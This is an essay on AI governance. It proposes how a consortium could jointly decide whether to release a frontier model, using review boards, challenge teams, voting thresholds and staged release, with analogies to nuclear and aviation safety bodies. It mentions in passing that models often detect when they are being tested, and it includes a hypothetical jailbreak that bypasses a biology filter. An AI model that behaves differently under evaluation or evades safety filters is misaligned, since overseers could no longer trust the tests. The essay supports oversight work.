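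Governments could also give conflicting orders, with one demanding that a consortium withdraw a model for safety reasons and another insisting on keeping it for its army or health service. CERN has largely avoided such demands because its Convention bars it from military work, but bridge powers that joined a project partly for its military benefits could hardly accept the same rule. The founders would have to agree beforehand whose orders the host must follow and what it should do while governments disagreed. If the consortium hosted the only copy of the model, it could suspend access until the governments settled the dispute, then restore it if the danger proved small. If members held their own copies, one could obey a withdrawal order while another ignored it, and the government that issued the order might never find out how many copies were still running.

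## What structure would make a joint release decision credible?

Even if governments sometimes overrule a consortium, its founders still have to decide who may release a model and who may stop a release. The cases suggest a structure with six parts: separate bodies for building, reviewing and deciding; risk thresholds that members fix before training; a second team assigned to attack the safety case; recorded dissent; staged release; and sanctions that restrict access to the model. For each part, there is at least one case in which something like it worked or its absence did harm. But nobody has tried all six together. The structure is an inference from other fields, and its parts might interfere with each other in ways that no single case could reveal.

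### Who builds, who reviews and who decides

| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Build team | Staff of the institutions that train the model | Trains the model and writes the safety case |
| Challenge team | Paid staff from other member institutions, plus outsiders | Tests the model with full access and attacks the safety case |
| Review board | Five experts, some from outside the consortium | Can block a release, or pause it for more tests |
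| Council | One representative of each member | Can approve or refuse a release that the review board has cleared |
| Host laboratory | The organisation that runs the computers | Keeps the weights and can suspend the model in an emergency |

The bird flu reviewers and the genome project's ethics group could only give advice, but in this design the council could not release a model that the review board had blocked. The drawback is that five unelected experts could hold up a project that governments and companies had paid for. Founders could limit that power by giving each reviewer a single fixed term and requiring written reasons for every objection, but they should not let the council remove a reviewer during a dispute.

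Members would set the risk thresholds before training, before anyone has a finished model to defend. Developers may not know enough to do this in detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A consortium could still agree on the unacceptable level of danger before training, and on the exact test before anyone sees a result. The review board could tighten a threshold at any time, but loosening one would require the board's consent and apply only to the next model. A threshold that proved too strict would therefore keep a useful model from the public for months.

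The challenge team would do the work of the "red team" that Calogero suggested for collider safety. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played that role by showing that the Moon's survival would not be reassuring if only collisions between gold nuclei were dangerous. A challenge team is expensive because it needs skilled staff and a lot of computing time. It also gives more people access to the weights, which makes theft easier. People whose job is to find faults may exaggerate them, so their pay should not depend on how many they report.

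Dissent needs a written record. OPERA's dissenters could only withhold their names, which told readers little about their reasons. Each objection would get a written answer, and both would go to the review board before it voted. People also need to be able to object without risking their jobs. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) heard evidence that air traffic staff had feared retaliation for raising concerns and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad, the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports.

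People who are protected from punishment can reveal facts that managers would otherwise miss. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway by mistake in 2017 and reported it voluntarily. The crew explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, and a flooded electrical box was found to have put out the runway lights. Written records also have drawbacks. Some people will write cautiously in case a lawyer reads their words, and the consortium would have to remove dangerous details before publishing an objection.

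Staged release would follow CERN's approach at 3.5 TeV, where a limit stayed in place until managers reviewed new measurements. Access could widen from the consortium's testers to a few partners, then all members, then the public through the host's computers. Before each step, the consortium would name a measurement, such as the share of 1,000 attempted jailbreaks that succeed. If the result was late or unclear, access would not change.

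But small trials can easily miss rare dangers. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The consortium would need roughly 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Each stage therefore has to include enough conversations to detect the danger it is meant to catch, which adds to the delay.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest sanctions that escalate from suspended voting rights to restricted access to sensitive technology and finally expulsion. The consortium could also cut a member's computing time. These penalties depend on keeping the weights at one host, but a thief or a government would then need to gain control of only one organisation to obtain them.

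Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes a security plan published in 2024 that would require several people to authorise access to the model weights. A consortium could split this authority between institutions in two countries. Both would have to agree to grant access, but either could revoke it.

### How many objections should stop a release?

Suppose that each of the five reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a real hazard and a 10% chance of objecting wrongly to a safe model. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much depends on the voting rule. If the reviewers judge independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* of *n* reviewers object:

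P(at least *k* objections) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Here *p* is the chance that one reviewer objects, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. For two or more objections to a hazardous model, it is quicker to subtract the chances of none and of exactly one: 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup> − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.91. The same calculation with *p* = 0.1 gives the figures for safe models:

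| Objections needed to block | Hazardous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 68% | 1% |

A simple majority, the most familiar rule, would let almost a third of hazardous models through. Letting any one reviewer block a release would catch nearly all of them but create many false alarms. If one model in ten is hazardous, the board would block about ten hazardous models and 37 safe ones out of every 100, so nearly four in five of its blocks would be mistakes.

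People tend to stop taking such warnings seriously. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) discusses a 2007 study of the automatic alerts that tell air traffic controllers two aircraft may be too close. An estimated 81 to 87% of these alerts were a nuisance, and rates that high may make controllers respond poorly to critical alerts.

The better rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. With the same one-in-ten rate, requiring two objections instead of one would let through about 0.8 more hazardous models per 100 and spare about 30 safe ones. The one-objection rule is therefore better only if releasing a hazardous model does at least 38 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That could easily be true for published weights but is less likely for hosted access. A sensible rule would let one reviewer block the publication of weights but require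 two objections to block hosted access.

These calculations assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a hazard has a 20% chance of falling into a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they trained in the same field or trust the same test. The two-objection rule then stops 73% of hazardous models instead of 91%. Adding similar reviewers cannot raise detection above 80%. Ten such reviewers, with three objections needed to block a release, would stop 79% of hazardous models and 7% of safe ones.

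On these assumptions, replacing two of the original five reviewers with independent ones who do not share the blind spot raises detection slightly more than adding any number of colleagues who do. When the other three miss a hazard, the chance that both newcomers notice it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. That adds about 7 percentage points (20% of 36%) and brings detection to just over 80%.

Adding a single independent reviewer would achieve nothing if one objection could not block hosted access, so the consortium should let any one reviewer pause a release while the challenge team runs a specific test. Recent models often detect when they are being tested, which weakens seeded or blind evaluations and could give every reviewer the same false reassurance.

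How a consortium chooses its reviewers also affects the blind spot. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the members of one of their expert boards nominate their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. This would preserve experience and make it harder for politicians to pack the board, but experts may nominate people who think as they do. A consortium could reserve two seats for nominees of outside bodies, such as a national academy or a safety regulator in another industry.

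### Twelve institutions and one model

A hypothetical consortium has 12 members: five universities, three companies, three national laboratories and a public computing centre that hosts it. Each has one vote on the council, and any wider release needs eight votes. Before training the model, the members agreed on a test in which volunteers without specialist training attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. If access to the model raises the volunteers' success rate by ten percentage points or more, the consortium will not give the public access.

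The build team tests the finished model with 400 volunteers. Of the 200 who work without it, 40 succeed, compared with 56 of the 200 who use it. The difference is 8 percentage points, just below the threshold, so the build team asks the review board to clear the model for public use on the host's computers.

The challenge team objects that the trial was too small. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 200), or about 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points.

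One of the companies expects a rival to release a similar model in three weeks and asks the council to vote at once. The chair refuses because the council cannot vote until the review board reports, and the board has 30 days to do so. The rules let the reviewers compare the model with models that are already public, as Apertus's developers did, but not with guesses about what a rival will release.

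Four reviewers want to clear the model, and the fifth objects. That objection pauses the release while the challenge team repeats the trial with 600 more volunteers in each group. In the combined results, 160 of 800 people succeed without the model and 200 of 800 succeed with it. The difference is now 5 percentage points, with a range of about 1 to 9, all below the threshold. The fifth reviewer still worries about jailbreaks and records a dissent, and the build team replies in writing. The proposal then goes to the council, because one objection cannot block hosted access, though it would have blocked a request to publish the weights.

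The council votes seven to five for release, one vote short of approval, so the model stays with its testers. One of the national laboratories then proposes a smaller release to 5,000 vetted users for 60 days, with a filter on questions about dangerous biology. This passes nine to three.

Three weeks later, an outside researcher finds a prompt that gets past the filter. The duty officer at the computing centre suspends all answers about biology within an hour, without calling a meeting. The build team writes a repair, which the challenge team breaks, and then a second, which holds. The review board lifts the suspension after a week, and the council receives a full account. If the board had failed to agree, the suspension would have continued.

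The FAA's response to the 2025 collision shows why one person on duty needs the power to act. Its rules called for testing the controllers for alcohol within two hours where possible. But according to Homendy, its managers normally discuss an accident in a conference call before deciding on tests, and this time they took almost three and a half hours to decide. The controllers had already left, and nobody tested them for alcohol. The NTSB recommended that a supervisor on site make the decision in future, without waiting for approval.

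In the imagined case, outsiders could check that members set the threshold before training, that reviewers considered the objection and that no single member could force a release. But the limited release comes about ten weeks after the build team's request, and the company's rival may have been selling its model for seven of those weeks. The company might leave and build the next model alone. An agreement could stop it from taking the weights, but its engineers would still know how the consortium had trained the model. A careful consortium therefore risks losing its most impatient members, who may be most in need of review.

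### What frontier companies do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have parts of this structure. Each has published a safety framework that links dangerous abilities to precautions. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Anthropic's framework has a long public record, so outsiders can see how such a policy changes under pressure.

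Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes "Risk Reports", which explain how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks their benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It dropped its earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

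The change was controversial because many people had understood Anthropic's old policy as a promise to stop, even if it had to stop alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a joint project would face the same problem. But the rewrite shows how easily a single company can change its own rules. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, though not all of them loosened the policy. In a consortium, members could refuse a weaker rule. This is one of the strongest reasons to make release decisions jointly, provided the founders make the rules hard to change.

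Anthropic has added some independent checks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little risk its model adds to what others have already created. The trust is a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

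An outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and if Anthropic considers that it has significantly redacted the report. A review board like the one in the table would instead examine every release. OpenAI gave part of its board a more direct power, announcing in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release over safety concerns. But the committee's members are OpenAI directors, so they are less independent than outside reviewers.

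Companies have also found it hard to follow detailed rules. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The admission is a good sign, but an outside reviewer should decide whether a missed rule mattered and whether to relax it. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Less certain measurements make it more important that the people interpreting them are independent.

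Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel for staff to report possible breaches of the company's safety policy. In a consortium, such reports should also go to the review board, because the employer may have a reason to ignore them.

### When industry safety bodies worked

Rivals have occasionally policed each other. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission urged the US nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) notes that a similar international body, WANO, followed the Chernobyl disaster.

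INPO has no legal authority over power companies. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months and relied on pressure from other members. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, chief executives heard the findings in person, and in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay its start-up until they had fixed a safety problem.

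*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes three sources of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) power over its members. The first was a shared reputation, because another accident anywhere would damage every company. The second was money. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and considers inspection results when setting premiums. The third was the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could revoke a licence. INPO once got a company's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

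Members took time to accept this. According to slides from the Washington think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the result unique, because the companies oversee INPO but let it put pressure on each of them. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence from its own board among the reasons it works. Only utility executives sit on that board, so this independence depends heavily on their restraint. Ellis also credits INPO's exclusive focus on safety, which a review board could copy by having no role in a model's commercial success.

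Trout regards the US nuclear industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. There is good evidence that INPO influenced its members, but it is harder to tell whether it made plants safer, because official regulation also became stricter after the accident. INPO also gave the public little reason to trust it, because its reports were confidential. GAO found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. One of these problems was faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. A consortium should likewise issue a public warning when only its members have been told about a problem.

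Aviation shows that competitors can share safety information without waiting for a disaster. In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which uses shared data to find dangers and recommends precautions that airlines adopt voluntarily. By 2018, 46 scheduled airlines took part in the main data-sharing programme. The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though it also credits new aircraft and regulations. Airlines were under some pressure to adopt the precautions, because FAA inspectors could watch a carrier more closely if it had ignored a known risk.

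The 2025 collision shows what can happen when nobody has to act on the data. Homendy reports that helicopters on two routes near Reagan National came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times. On one route, a helicopter at the highest recommended altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching one of the runways. FAA rules required annual reviews of the routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried them out.

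After an earlier near miss, a working group recommended that the FAA move or remove that route, but the FAA did not do so, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the agency failed to act on warnings from its own local staff. The regulator was mainly at fault, not the airlines' safety team, but the case supports giving reviewers the power to block a release. A consortium could also make each approval expire on a set date, so that access narrows automatically if nobody carries out the next review.

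*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from these two industries that voluntary bodies can help make frontier AI safer. AI companies already have one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. Conditions are also less favourable for AI companies. Power companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing each other their plants. Airlines compete for passengers, but a near-miss report reveals much less about an airline's product than training details reveal about an AI company's model. Competition law may also discourage AI companies from making agreements with each other, even about safety.

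Two proposals are meant to supply the missing pressure. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together and that inspects them all. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing a model. Ball's scheme might attract developers faster, but they could look for the most lenient certifier, a risk he tries to limit through government oversight. Trout's insurance requirement would be harder to avoid, although no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

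A consortium could make either a condition of membership, and should do so before its first large training run. Since 1975, US law had required nuclear operators to help pay for each other's major accidents, but only after an accident happened. Trout points out that operators did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay premiums in advance.
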